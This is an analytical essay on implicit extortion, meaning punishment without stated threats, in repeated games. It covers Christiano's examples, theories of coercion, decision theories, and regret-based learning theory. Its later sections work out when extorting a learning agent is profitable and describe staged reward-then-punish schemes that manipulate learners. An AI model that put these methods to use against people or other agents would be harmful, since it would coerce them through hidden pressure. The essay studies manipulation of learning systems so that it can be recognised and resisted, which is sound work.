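# Implicit extortion in repeated interaction, and whether a decision theory can avoid giving in to it

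## What is implicit extortion?

Implicit extortion is pressuring someone to do something without stating a threat. Each time the victim doesn't comply, the extorter harms them without explanation, and the victim learns from experience that refusing leads to harm. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), named the pattern in a 2018 post. He was mainly worried about learning programs, but the pattern is a matter of game theory and decision theory, and people and organisations can also be the extorter or the victim.

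In Christiano's most blatant case, one party sends another a request for $100 every day. The sender launches a cyberattack only on days when the money does not come, even though attacking leaves the sender worse off too. The sender never states the threat. A person would recognize the extortion at once and respond accordingly. Christiano argued that a simple learning program might learn only that days go better when it pays, and so it would pay.

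Christiano called the party under pressure the target, T, and the party applying the pressure the manipulator, M. The target action is whatever M wants T to do. Here it is a payment, but M might also want T to leak information, buy a particular product or handicap itself in a contest. The destructive action is what M does when T refuses. Here it is a cyberattack, but it could also be spreading rumours, a price war or a physical assault. By his definition, the destructive action hurts both parties. Unlike a thief, who gains from each theft, M loses from each attack and attacks only to influence what T does later.

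In explicit extortion, which is what "extortion" ordinarily means, M states a threat and its condition before T chooses. *Blackmail / Extortion*, an entry by Ravid and Raemon in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, defines extortion as threatening someone to get them to give you something, and treats blackmail as the narrower case in which the threat is to reveal information. In implicit extortion, M punishes refusals without announcing that it will, so T sees only a pattern of outcomes. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, similarly describes an implicit attacker who, instead of threatening harm, inflicts it after every refusal until the victim has learned what to do.

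The wiki definition, read strictly, would exclude implicit extortion, since nobody makes a threat. Christiano still called it extortion because the incentives match. In both kinds, T would prefer not to be the sort of party that gives in, because then the bad things would not happen to it, and M loses little as long as it seldom has to carry out the harm. But T knows from the start what M wants and what will follow a refusal only if M makes a threat. Otherwise T has to work this out from events, and may never do so.

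### The figures

In Christiano's example of a demand for money, if T pays, M receives $100 from T. If T refuses and M punishes the refusal, T loses $150 and M loses $500.

| What happens on a given day | Result for T | Result for M |
|---|---|---|
| T pays | −$100 | +$100 |
| T refuses and M punishes | −$150 | −$500 |
| T refuses and M does nothing | $0 | $0 |

If M punishes every refusal, T saves $50 a day by paying. Over ten days, T loses $1,000 if it always pays and $1,500 if it always refuses.

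Once T has refused, an attack costs M $500 and brings it nothing that day, so in a single encounter M would do better to leave without attacking. Ten such attacks in a row would cost it $5,000. An attack makes sense only as an investment in T's later payments, and whether it pays off depends on how often T keeps refusing.

### The hidden smear campaign

In Christiano's second case, unlike the daily request for money, T doesn't even know that somebody wants something. Every time T tries to change its product, M runs a smear campaign against the change and disguises it as a grassroots protest. The target action is now an omission, because M wants T to leave the product alone.

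In the first case, T sees a request from an identifiable sender, then its own choice, then an attack or no attack. T may not know for certain who is behind the attacks, but the request makes the sender an obvious suspect with an obvious motive. In the second case, T sees a product change followed by angry customers. This could equally well be because M is manipulating T or because the customers simply dislike changes, and Christiano's point was that T might have no way of telling which.

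Suppose the same figures apply here: giving up a change costs T $100 in lost sales, a campaign costs T $150, and running one costs M $500. T's accounts then show a $100 loss when it leaves the product alone and a $150 loss when it changes it. They would show the same losses if M did not exist and customers simply disliked change. T would then be right to learn to make fewer changes, but when M is behind the losses, making fewer changes is compliance, and T could comply for years without knowing that anyone wanted it to.

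### Repeated games, policies and learners

In a repeated game, the same players play a single round, called the stage game, again and again. Each player therefore has to consider how today's move will affect the other's later moves. M's conduct closely resembles a trigger strategy, in which a player starts out cooperating and punishes the other for departing from the expected behaviour. In the variant called grim trigger, one departure brings permanent punishment, whereas in tit for tat, punishment lasts only as long as the departures do. M's rule is closer to tit for tat, since M attacks only on the days when T refuses.

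A rule of this sort is a policy: it fixes what an agent does in every situation it may observe. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe policies as mappings from observations to actions. To take a very small example, suppose that all T can observe on a given morning is whether an attack came the day before. T then has four policies to choose from:

- always pay
- never pay
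- pay only after an attack
- pay only after a quiet day

A single act may not be enough to identify T's policy. A payment on the morning after an attack fits two of the four policies. An onlooker who sees only that payment can't tell whether T always pays or pays only when hurt. If the onlooker knew T's policy, they could predict what T would do on every later morning.

T may be a learner, an agent that repeats actions that were rewarded, rather than one that chose its policy by deliberation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes the simplest kind of learner as "model-free", meaning that it learns the expected value of each action from the rewards that follow, without building an explicit model of the world.

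The daily demand shows how this works. Suppose T tracks the average result of each action so far, and both averages start at zero. Each day T takes the action with the higher average.

1. On the first day the numbers are equal and T happens to refuse. M attacks, and the number for refusing drops to −150.
2. On the second day zero beats −150, so T pays. The number for paying drops to −100.
3. On the third day T compares −100 with −150 and pays again. The averages no longer move, and T pays on every later day as well.

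T needed only one attack to learn this. If the results were noisier, T would learn the same thing more slowly. Neither of T's two numbers represents M, a demand or a motive.

A more elaborate learner does not obviously do better. In the same agenda, an agent is "model-based" if it represents the world explicitly and evaluates actions by simulating their effects. Christiano thought such an agent would still pay, because it would add to its model that failing to pay brings on an attack, and plan accordingly.

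The learner in the example has a weakness apart from its vulnerability to extortion. If M kept sending requests but stopped attacking, T would keep paying for ever, because it would never refuse and so never discover that the attacks had stopped. The usual remedy is exploration, in which a learner tries something other than its currently best-rated action on some fraction of occasions, called the exploration rate ε. With ε = 0.1, T refuses on about one day in ten. If M still punishes refusals, it attacks T that day, and T goes back to paying the next. If M has stopped, T's estimate of the value of refusing rises, and T eventually stops paying.

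### Four decision theories

A learner of this kind chooses by its averages. A decision theory is a more general account of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda describes it roughly as the question of which dependences an agent takes into account when it predicts the outcomes of its actions. T's payment may have effects, and it may also be evidence of things it does not cause, such as what sort of agent T is and what M expected T to do. Four decision theories differ over which of these connections should count.

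- Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it has observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe it as counting only what an action brings about, directly or indirectly, and as the present academic standard.
- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act on condition of which the expected outcome is best. As Yudkowsky and Soares phrase it, the agent looks for the act that would be the best news to hear it had taken, and it does not matter whether the act produces the good outcome or merely goes along with it.
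- Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, and then follows it. What the agent goes on to observe settles which part of the policy applies, and does not reopen the choice of policy.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. If M forecasts T's behaviour from an accurate model of T's reasoning, T treats the forecast as something that varies with its own choice.

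UDT and FDT overlap a good deal. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note that neither has a formal definition, which makes them hard to compare, but that their proponents appear to have the same kinds of dependence in mind. In the paper's reconstruction, FDT is also updateless, meaning that the agent evaluates its options without conditioning on what it has observed.

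### Where the idea comes from, and what it leaves open

Christiano's post was out by 23 April 2018, when Shah summarised it in a newsletter. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory the year before and had gone on to alignment research at OpenAI (Filan 2021), which explains the post's emphasis on learning programs. He thought that programs trained by reward were especially easy to extort in this way, and that this could cause trouble once people used them for high-stakes work among other strategic agents. He expected that many people had made the point before him, and wanted to draw attention to it and examine it more carefully. At least the ingredients do seem to be older, since game theorists were already analysing trigger strategies in the early 1970s.

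Shah agreed that the problem sounded hard but doubted that anyone had to solve it. He reasoned that a target that detects implicit extortion can take steps against it, so a successful manipulator would have to be capable enough to hide the whole scheme, and perhaps no manipulator will be that capable.

This relies mostly on detection, and it is not obvious that detection is enough. Suppose T knows who M is, what M demands each day, and that an attack will follow every refusal. Paying still costs $100 and refusing still costs $150, so this knowledge alone gives T no reason to refuse. Any such reason has to come from the way T chooses, perhaps from evaluating policies instead of single acts. Now suppose instead that T has firmly adopted a policy of never giving in to extortion, but all it sees is angry customers after each change to its product. T can't apply the policy until it knows whether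 this is extortion. Can a way of choosing protect T by itself, or does its protection depend on what T knows about where the harm comes from?

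## How does it differ from a threat, a trade and a natural hazard?

When M states a threat, T knows who would do the harm and why before deciding whether to pay. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a threat as a commitment, made to influence someone else's behavior, to do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. M's cyberattack fits this description, because M loses $500 by launching it. Schelling contrasted threats with promises, which can also commit the speaker to a loss. The maker of a promise takes that loss when the promise works, because the reward then falls due, while the maker of a threat takes it when the threat fails. If T believes M's threat and pays, M collects $100 and spends nothing.

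A threat works only if it reaches T. If the message gets lost, M has committed itself to an attack that can't influence anyone's choice. An implicit extorter doesn't need a message, since T learns from the attacks themselves.

T therefore learns the condition late, and even then it knows less than it would have learned from a stated threat. It doesn't know, for example, whether $80 would have been enough or whether a payment two days late counts. A target that has heard a threat can ask, make a counteroffer or reply that it never pays, but the victim of the smear campaign has nobody to reply to.

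### Credibility and its cost

Carrying out a threat usually leaves M worse off, so T has some reason to suspect a bluff. To make the threat more credible, M can stake its reputation on following through. It can also carry out part of the threat, which *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is feasible, lists as a way to show commitment. An implicit extorter can't bluff because it has made no claim for T to doubt, and T only has to expect M to keep acting as it has before.

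M builds this kind of credibility by attacking at a loss before receiving any payments. It takes five payments to recover the loss from each attack, so if T held out for ten attacks, M would need fifty payments to break even.

Many extorters both state threats and carry them out. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter carries out the threat against it, and the other nineteen see that the threat was serious. The extorter may even hope that somebody resists. An M that hides its part in the harm gives up this advantage. Other companies may notice that product changes lead to protests and make fewer changes themselves, but they don't learn to fear M, so M can't use its reputation to demand anything else from them.

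In return, T may never suspect anyone. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* pointed out that subtle extortion can also reduce the extorter's legal liability, even when it fools nobody.

On the philosopher Robert Nozick's influential account, a well-hidden M isn't coercing T at all. Nozick argued in a 1969 essay that one person coerces another only if several conditions hold, which Scott Anderson lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. Two are that the coercer communicates a credible claim about what will follow, and that the other person complies partly to make the coercer less likely to bring it about. The smear campaign meets neither condition. M has made no such claim to T, and although T leaves its product alone to avoid protests, it isn't trying to stop M from organising them. Anderson adds in *Notes to Coercion*, in the same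 encyclopedia, that destroying someone's property might also count as coercion by direct force, if the aim is to alter or limit what the owner can do. That is closer to the cyberattack, though M mainly wants to change what T chooses.

### Why the payoffs don't settle it

Trade is harder to distinguish from either kind of extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. T and M both do better if T pays than if T refuses and M attacks, T by $50 and M by $600. Likewise, a diner and a cook both do better if the diner pays $5 for a hamburger than if the diner leaves hungry.

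Suppose T's neighbour plays loud music and offers to turn it down for $10. Perhaps he loves loud music and wants something in return for giving it up. Or perhaps he doesn't care for it, and plays it so that people will pay him to stop. Either way, T can pay $10 for quiet or put up with the noise. Most people would call the offer a trade in the first case and extortion in the second.

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* uses this sort of case to raise a general objection. People tell extortion from trade by comparing the options with a "default" in which the other party never made the proposal. But by the time T has to choose, that default is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should matter. Yet without some such comparison, not blowing up T's car would look like a gift to T. The post hypothesizes that people may simply call a situation "blackmail" when their intuition already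 tells them not to cooperate. If so, anyone following the rule "don't respond to blackmail" still relies mostly on intuition to decide when it applies.

The objection holds for a payoff table with only two rows, one for agreement and one for no agreement. For the daily demand, we can add a third row in which M leaves T alone, and this row shows that M is an extorter. Implicit extortion is difficult for T because it may have seen only the other two rows. If M punishes every refusal, T's records contain no day on which it kept its money and nothing happened.

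### Baselines

Most philosophers who write about coercion distinguish threats from offers by choosing a baseline, the situation against which a proposal counts as making someone better or worse off. Nozick used the normal or expected course of events. Normally nobody harms a passer-by for keeping her valuables, so a robber who proposes to do so is making a threat. A cook who won't hand over a hamburger until the diner pays leaves the diner no worse off than normal, so the cook is making an offer.

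Armstrong puts the idea into the form of a game in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter either lets the default happen or makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry the threat out. For this to be extortion, four things must hold:

- Surrender is the extorter's best outcome.
- Surrender is worse for the victim than the default.
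- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either the default or backing down.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

If the default is that M leaves T alone and both get $0, the daily demand meets all four conditions. The conditions concern only outcomes, so they hold whether or not M says anything. The hamburger sale fails the second condition, because a diner who wants a hamburger at that price is better off buying it than not dealing with the cook at all.

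The distinction then depends on what counts as the default, as Armstrong stressed. In a pay dispute at a shrinking company, the union may say that the default is the company's long record of decent pay, while the managers say that it is staying profitable. Price rises are also hard to classify. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) presents it, Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick was that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a less attractive offer.

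Repetition makes the expected course of events an even less reliable baseline. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. After a year, an implicit extorter has also changed what usually happens. T now expects an attack after every refusal, so the attack is normal when judged against the expected course of events.

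Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. Michael Gorr went further and based the answer on the recipient's preferences in every case. He accepted that this makes Smith guilty of coercing Jones if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee. The neighbour who simply loves loud music would also be coercing T by that standard.

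A purely moral baseline works better here. In his 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. M ought not to attack T, even if it does so regularly. But T needs to know who is responsible before it can use this baseline. T sees the same protest whether it comes from customers, who are entitled to complain about a change they dislike, or from a rival faking their complaints, which it isn't entitled to do.

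### Christiano's test

In the discussion under *Implicit extortion*, Christiano suggested distinguishing extortion from trade by how other people's expectations affect T. T is worse off if they expect T to pay extorters, but better off if they expect T to pay trading partners. He was willing to treat this as a definition, though he allowed that there might be better ones.

A commenter replied that people pay an extorter or a cook only when they expect to be better off for it. This is true at the moment of payment, when M is already prepared to attack. Christiano's test applies earlier, when M is deciding whether T is worth approaching. The results below assume the hamburger is worth $8 to T and the noise would cost T $30.

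| Case | Others expect T to pay | Others expect T to refuse | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily demand | M makes its demand and T loses $100 | M has no reason to attack and T loses nothing | Extortion |
| Hamburger for $5 | The cook makes it and T gains $3 | The cook doesn't make it and T gains nothing | Trade |
| Neighbour who loves loud music | T pays $10 for quiet | He plays it anyway and T loses $30 | Trade |
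| Neighbour who plays it for the money | T pays $10 for quiet | He doesn't bother and T has quiet for nothing | Extortion |
| Rain | It rains | It rains just as often | Neither |

The rain example comes from another objection in the same discussion. Carrying an umbrella could be described as giving in to a threat of getting wet, and T learns to carry one much as it learns to pay M. Christiano answered that someone makes a threat because they expect it to change T's behaviour, whereas it rains whether or not T would respond by carrying an umbrella.

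Harm after a refusal is policy-dependent if it would not occur, or would stop, once others expected T to refuse. It is policy-independent if it would occur whatever they expected T's policy to be. In his encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people, not mere circumstances, can coerce. Christiano's test doesn't need a separate rule about this. The hobbyist's music is policy-independent, like rain, even though it comes from a person.

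A cook who expects T to refuse anything above $4 may well sell the hamburger for $4, so T gains from a reputation for refusing high prices even though the cook is not an extorter. The test therefore has to compare a T that makes such deals with a T that never does. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* said more plainly that you want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick you.

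### Locks, tips and fines

The commenter who brought up the hamburger compared it with two other demands. In one, somebody demands $60 from T and threatens to put a lock on T's storage unit otherwise. If this is a stranger, it is extortion, since a stranger has no reason to buy a lock for someone who will never pay. If it is the owner of the building and the $60 is rent, T is better off with a reputation for paying, because an owner who expected T not to pay wouldn't have rented T the unit.

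The other demand is for a daily tip, without which the barista might make T's latte with a little less care. If the barista makes an ordinary latte for everybody and takes extra trouble for people who tip, T is buying the extra trouble. But if the barista would otherwise make every latte well, and spoils T's on the days without a tip so that T will learn to leave one, that would be implicit extortion on a very small scale. In that case, the barista would stop spoiling the latte after deciding that T would never learn, because the effort would be wasted. T could drink there for months without finding out which it was, because in both cases the coffee is better on the days when T tips.

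Lawful sanctions are harder to distinguish from extortion. Laws are public, but someone who has never read the litter rules may learn them from being fined, much as T learns from attacks. Suppose a town spends more on enforcing its litter fines than it collects. If the town knew that fines would never change one person's behaviour, it might stop fining that person, who would then be better off. Under Christiano's test, applied only to the town and that person, the fine is extortion.

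The answer changes if other people's expectations also count. Anderson's notes observe that people may want to be subject to the criminal law because it assures others that they will behave, which makes others less wary of dealing with them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* widens the comparison further and asks whether the average person is better or worse off with a practice than without it. Its example is punishing people who fail to help in an emergency. This is technically extortion for a complete egoist, who would help nobody by default, but the average person still gains from such laws and has reason to support them.

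A moral baseline shows more directly that the town isn't coercing anyone, since nobody has a right to litter without a fine. However, it also implies that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" isn't coercing anyone, and Kiener reports that opponents of moral baselines object to this. In any case, a person deciding whether to litter mostly needs to know whether the town will stop fining them if they keep doing it. If it will go on however often they offend, the fines are policy-independent, and the person should treat the fines like the weather.

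The test correctly distinguishes tit for tat from extortion, even though tit for tat, like M, punishes without announcing it. If people expect T never to cooperate, they have no reason to start working with it, and T loses what they could have achieved together, whereas M would leave such a T alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites tit for tat as an example of retaliation that may benefit most agents. Some other strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also reward cooperation but are less harmless, because they secure the larger share of the gains for the player who uses them.

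### Where the test goes wrong

Armstrong's extorter with twenty targets is a harder case for Christiano's test. Suppose M knows that T will never pay and attacks it anyway, to keep the other nineteen in line. T then loses $150 if M expects it to refuse and only $100 if M expects it to pay. T is better off with a reputation for paying, so by the test, M counts as a trading partner. Armstrong took almost the opposite view in the comments on his post, where he distinguished extortion by the fact that the extorter can gain from punishing even a target who is certain never to give in. The two views are consistent if the test covers all twenty targets at once. If M expected all of them to refuse, it would have no reason to attack, because an attack would frighten nobody into paying.

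The test also depends on what M is like. Suppose M demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. If M is decent and would rescue the child even without expecting payment, the demand counts as extortion. But the same demand counts as trade if M is callous and would otherwise walk on, which seems wrong. One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* noticed that this gives people a reason to become cruel, so that their threats will look like offers.

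It is easier for an extortionist to seem like a natural hazard than to be one. Armstrong's examples include a negotiator who says that he is happy with the terms himself but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives. He is presenting a threat as something outside his control. The hidden smear campaign has the same effect, because T mistakes it for genuine anger and has no reason to think that such anger would stop if people expected T to ignore it.

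Policy-dependent harm doesn't require a plan. In another of Armstrong's cases, a photographer sells compromising pictures back to the couples in them. He may look for places where couples meet in secret, or he may work in such a place without any such intention, while photographers who worked elsewhere couldn't make a living and changed jobs. Even in the second case, where nobody set out to extort anyone, the couples' payments keep the photographers there. If others expected couples never to pay, fewer photographers would be in a position to take the pictures.

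## When does extorting a learner pay?

In *Implicit extortion*, Christiano calculates what M earns from a learner that has already learned to pay and still explores at a rate of ε = 0.1. M asks for $100 ten times. T pays nine times and refuses once, as an experiment. M collects $900, spends $500 on one attack and keeps $400, while T loses $1,050.

The result changes quickly with the exploration rate. These are M's accounts for 100 requests if it punishes every refusal:

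| Share of requests T refuses | M collects | M spends on attacks | M's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,900 | $500 | $9,400 |
| 10% | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| One in six | $8,333 | $8,333 | $0 |
| 20% | $8,000 | $10,000 | −$2,000 |

M breaks even at ε = 1/6, because five payments of $100 are then just enough to pay for one attack.

### The profit condition

Christiano generalised this with two ratios. Payment efficiency is what M gains from the target action divided by what it costs T. For a cash payment it is 1, since M receives everything T gives up. If T instead leaks a document that is worth $40 to M and costs T $100 in lost sales, it is 0.4. Destructive efficiency is the harm an attack does to T divided by what the attack costs M. An attack that does $150 of harm to T and costs M $500 has a destructive efficiency of 0.3.

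His rule was that M can profit when the product of the two efficiencies is greater than ε. In the example the product is 0.3, so by this rule M could profit until T refuses 30% of the time, but in the table M loses money at 20%. The rule is an approximation that ignores the payments M misses when T refuses. It also assumes that M does no more harm than it needs to.

To get the exact condition, let p be payment efficiency, d destructive efficiency and c the cost to T of complying. T learns to comply only if refusing costs it at least c on average, and doing that much harm costs M c/d. M receives p × c on a share 1 − ε of occasions and spends c/d on the rest, so it profits when

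(1 − ε) × p × c > ε × c/d

which simplifies to

p × d > ε/(1 − ε)

For small ε, this is almost the same as Christiano's rule. The right-hand side is 0.111 when ε is 0.1 and 0.0101 when ε is 0.01. With a product of 0.3, M breaks even at ε = 3/13, or about 23%.

The remaining gap, between 23% and one in six, arises because M's attack costs T $150 when slightly more than $100 would be enough. M could close the gap by demanding just under $150. Or it could attack after only slightly more than two-thirds of refusals, chosen at random, which would still make refusing cost T more than $100 on average.

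A commenter on Christiano's post suggested testing extortion in a simulated world where T can give up 10 points to give M 100, and M can give up 100 points to make T lose 100. The product of the efficiencies is 10. An attack takes ten times as many points from T as giving in does, so M can make refusing the worse choice for T by attacking after just over one refusal in ten. M can then profit until T refuses about 91% of the time, whereas if it attacks after every refusal, it breaks even when T refuses half the time.

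Christiano thought that real cases often have a payment efficiency of about 1 and a destructive efficiency above 1, and that extortion is then possible whatever the value of ε. This is slightly too strong, because if the two efficiencies multiply to exactly 1, M profits only if T refuses less than half the time. But few learners explore that much. As Christiano pointed out, trying something crazy 10% of the time just to see what happens is a bad idea, at least with complex, high-level actions. T could refuse at random more often to make itself less profitable to extort, although each refusal would cost it $50 more than paying.

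### Getting T to start paying

These figures cover only the period after T has learned to pay. Before then, T may refuse most requests, and M has to punish each refusal. The simple learner described earlier needed only one attack, but a learner with noisier results might need many more. If M has to launch ten attacks before T learns, it then needs 125 requests, at an average profit of $40 each, to recover what the attacks cost.

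Christiano described a cheaper way to begin, in which M rewards the target action first and switches to punishment later. M might send T $20 every time T sends $10. Each reward costs M a net $10, so fifty rewards cost as much as one attack. Once T is sending money regularly, M reduces its payment towards $10, then starts punishing refusals while reducing the payment further.

A learner that compares average outcomes responds only to the difference between paying and refusing, whether that difference comes from a reward or from avoiding harm. The first row below uses Christiano's figures, the last is the daily demand, and the middle two are illustrative.

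| Stage | T sends | M sends back | Harm if T refuses | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reward | $10 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| Small reward | $10 | $12 | $0 | $2 |
| Reward and punishment | $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| Punishment only | $100 | $0 | $150 | $50 |

By the time M has to punish refusals, T refuses only when it explores, so M avoids the expensive phase in which most requests end in an attack. By Christiano's test, the arrangement starts as a trade and ends as extortion, but at every stage T does better by paying than by refusing.

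### Why T doesn't learn its way out

If would-be manipulators judge T by its past behaviour, paying also makes T a more attractive target, a cost that T's averages don't capture. Suppose T pays M throughout the spring, and another extorter hears about this and sends its own demand in the autumn. T now loses a second $100 a day because it paid in the spring. But a simple learner attributes the autumn's losses to its actions in the autumn, when paying is again cheaper than refusing. Working out which earlier action led to a later result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the delay grows.

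A longer memory would not be enough by itself. Manipulators care about T's settled habits, and one refusal in ten doesn't make T look like someone who refuses, so T never learns from its experiments what a reputation for refusing would be worth. To find out, T would have to keep refusing until other people noticed, and refusing would look like a mistake the whole time. A learner that adjusts every day or every week would go back to paying long before then. Christiano thought it basically impossible for a standard learning program to learn to avoid the problem, because the bad consequences take longer to appear than the program takes to change its policy.

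*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes the classical model of learning from repeated choices as "stateless", meaning that an action affects the payoff in the current round but not in later ones. The model therefore has no place for reputation.

Evolution also works by trial and error, but Christiano argued that few agents can extort it because they would have to plan over many generations of their target. People can do this with bacteria, which reproduce quickly. When some bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, we make an extra effort to wipe them out with another, even though we couldn't do this if the resistance were widespread. Christiano considered this effectively implicit extortion, where the target action is staying vulnerable to the first antibiotic.

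A T that plans ahead still pays, like the model-based learner described earlier, if its model contains only the rule that a refusal brings an attack the same day. Looking further ahead only makes paying seem better, because the predicted saving grows from $1,500 over thirty days to $18,250 over a year.

T can see a reason to refuse only if its model links the attacks to its own past choices. Suppose M gives up after ten refusals in a row. Refusing then costs T $1,500 in total, less than it would pay M in sixteen days. But T has to discover this, and if it refuses on a random 10% of days, the chance that any particular ten days in a row are all refusals is one in ten billion.

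Christiano traced the problem to the very general method of learning an opaque causal model (one that predicts what follows an action without explaining why) and using it to make decisions. He thought anyone who gave this up would be at a serious disadvantage, because the world is full of complicated processes that people can learn about by experiment but can't model explicitly.

### Regret and policy regret

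Learning theorists can describe precisely what T is missing. They usually measure a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had chosen the single best action in every round. A "no-regret" learner has an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Its total regret can still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that this measure becomes inadequate when the opponent reacts to what the learner does. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be T's actions, and let fₜ be its loss on day t, which may depend on everything T has done so far. If T doesn't randomise, the two measures are:

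- Regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)
- Policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces only today's action with y, so the opponent still reacts to what T really did on earlier days. Policy regret replaces T's whole history with y and includes how the opponent would have reacted. Arora and colleagues pointed out that the scenario ordinary regret uses for comparison could never happen, because T would have to play one sequence while the opponent responded to another.

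Suppose T pays M on each of 100 days and loses $10,000. What would refusing have cost?

| M's rule | Cost of refusing, as ordinary regret counts it | Cost of refusing on all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Punish every refusal | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Stop punishing after ten refusals in a row | $15,000 | $1,500 |

Against an M that gives up, T's ordinary regret is zero but its policy regret is $8,500. Given T's earlier payments, refusing on any one day would have led to an attack. M would have stopped if T had kept refusing, but only a comparison of whole histories shows this.

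However, if M punishes every refusal regardless of T's record, both measures favour paying. Policy regret measures how much better T could have done against M's rule, taking that rule as given. It doesn't account for whether M would have adopted the same rule if it had expected T to refuse, so even a learner with no policy regret pays a committed manipulator.

### What T can learn depends on how long M remembers

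Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that looks only at the learner's first action and, depending on what it was, either harms the learner in every later round or never does. One extorter might harm T in every later round because it paid in the first, and another because it refused. T can't tell which one it has met until after it has made that first choice.

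Arora and colleagues showed that a learner with low ordinary regret can also achieve low policy regret if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m actions. The learner repeats one action for a block of more than m rounds and treats the average loss over the block as a single result. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret grows no faster than n^(2/3) over n rounds, so the average regret per round falls to zero.

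If T refuses for a block of thirty days against the M that gives up after ten refusals, it suffers ten attacks and then has twenty quiet days, an average loss of $50 a day. A block of payments costs $100 a day, so T learns to refuse. If it explores in one block out of ten, it should find this out in about ten months. Twelve-day blocks would be too short, even though they are longer than M's memory, because the first block of refusals would cost $125 a day.

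The guarantee applies to the long run, which can be very long. With the formula that Arora and colleagues use for block length, T would choose fifteen-day blocks only if it expected about 33,000 daily demands, which would take ninety years. T can use longer blocks sooner, but then it learns more slowly, and M can respond by holding out longer than a block lasts.

Later research also ties what is learnable to memory. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) revisits the subject for games. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent also has a limited memory, and its response settles once the learner has held the same policy for m episodes. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) compare the learner with strategies that can react to events and change over time. They prove that low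 regret in this stronger sense is possible only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories.

Liu and colleagues also found that limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds is not enough, since players can store information in their own actions. Suppose M remembers only the previous day, and attacks if T refused or M attacked on that day. A single refusal then makes M attack every day from then on. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially.

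### Planning against a learner

So far M has followed a simple rule, but if M knows how T learns, it can also plan against T. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, such an "optimizer" can get arbitrarily close to the game's Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy to which the other player then makes its best response.

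In the daily demand, we can treat M as choosing between two rules, punishing refusals and ignoring them. If M commits to punishing, T's best response is to pay, and M receives $100 a day. T never pays more than that, so M's Stackelberg value is $100 a day. The result of Deng and colleagues then implies that M can collect almost $100 a day in the long run from any no-regret learner.

Exploration is therefore a poor defence. If M punishes consistently, each refusal costs T $50 more than paying, so a no-regret learner must refuse on a shrinking share of days. As ε approaches zero, extortion eventually meets the profit condition however expensive the attacks are, provided M can wait long enough. This makes a learner that meets the usual standard of no regret an especially good target.

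Deng and colleagues also proved that when the learner has only two actions, as T does here, the optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value. With three actions it sometimes can, if the learner favours the action with the best total so far, as many popular learning methods do. In their example, the optimizer spends the first half of the game making one of the learner's actions look very bad. It then changes its play so that this action becomes the learner's best choice. The learner still avoids the action for almost all of the second half because of its poor record, and chooses one that suits the optimizer instead. The optimizer earns about 1 per round, although the game's Stackelberg value is zero. Starting with rewards works similarly, since it also relies on T's experience of an earlier phase.

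Learners can protect themselves against this by having low swap regret, which means that T couldn't have done much better by switching to some other action in every round where it chose a given one. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that, when there is one learner, the no-swap-regret methods are exactly the no-regret methods that are "non-manipulable". An opponent facing a non-manipulable learner gains nothing by adapting its play over time instead of using one fixed strategy.

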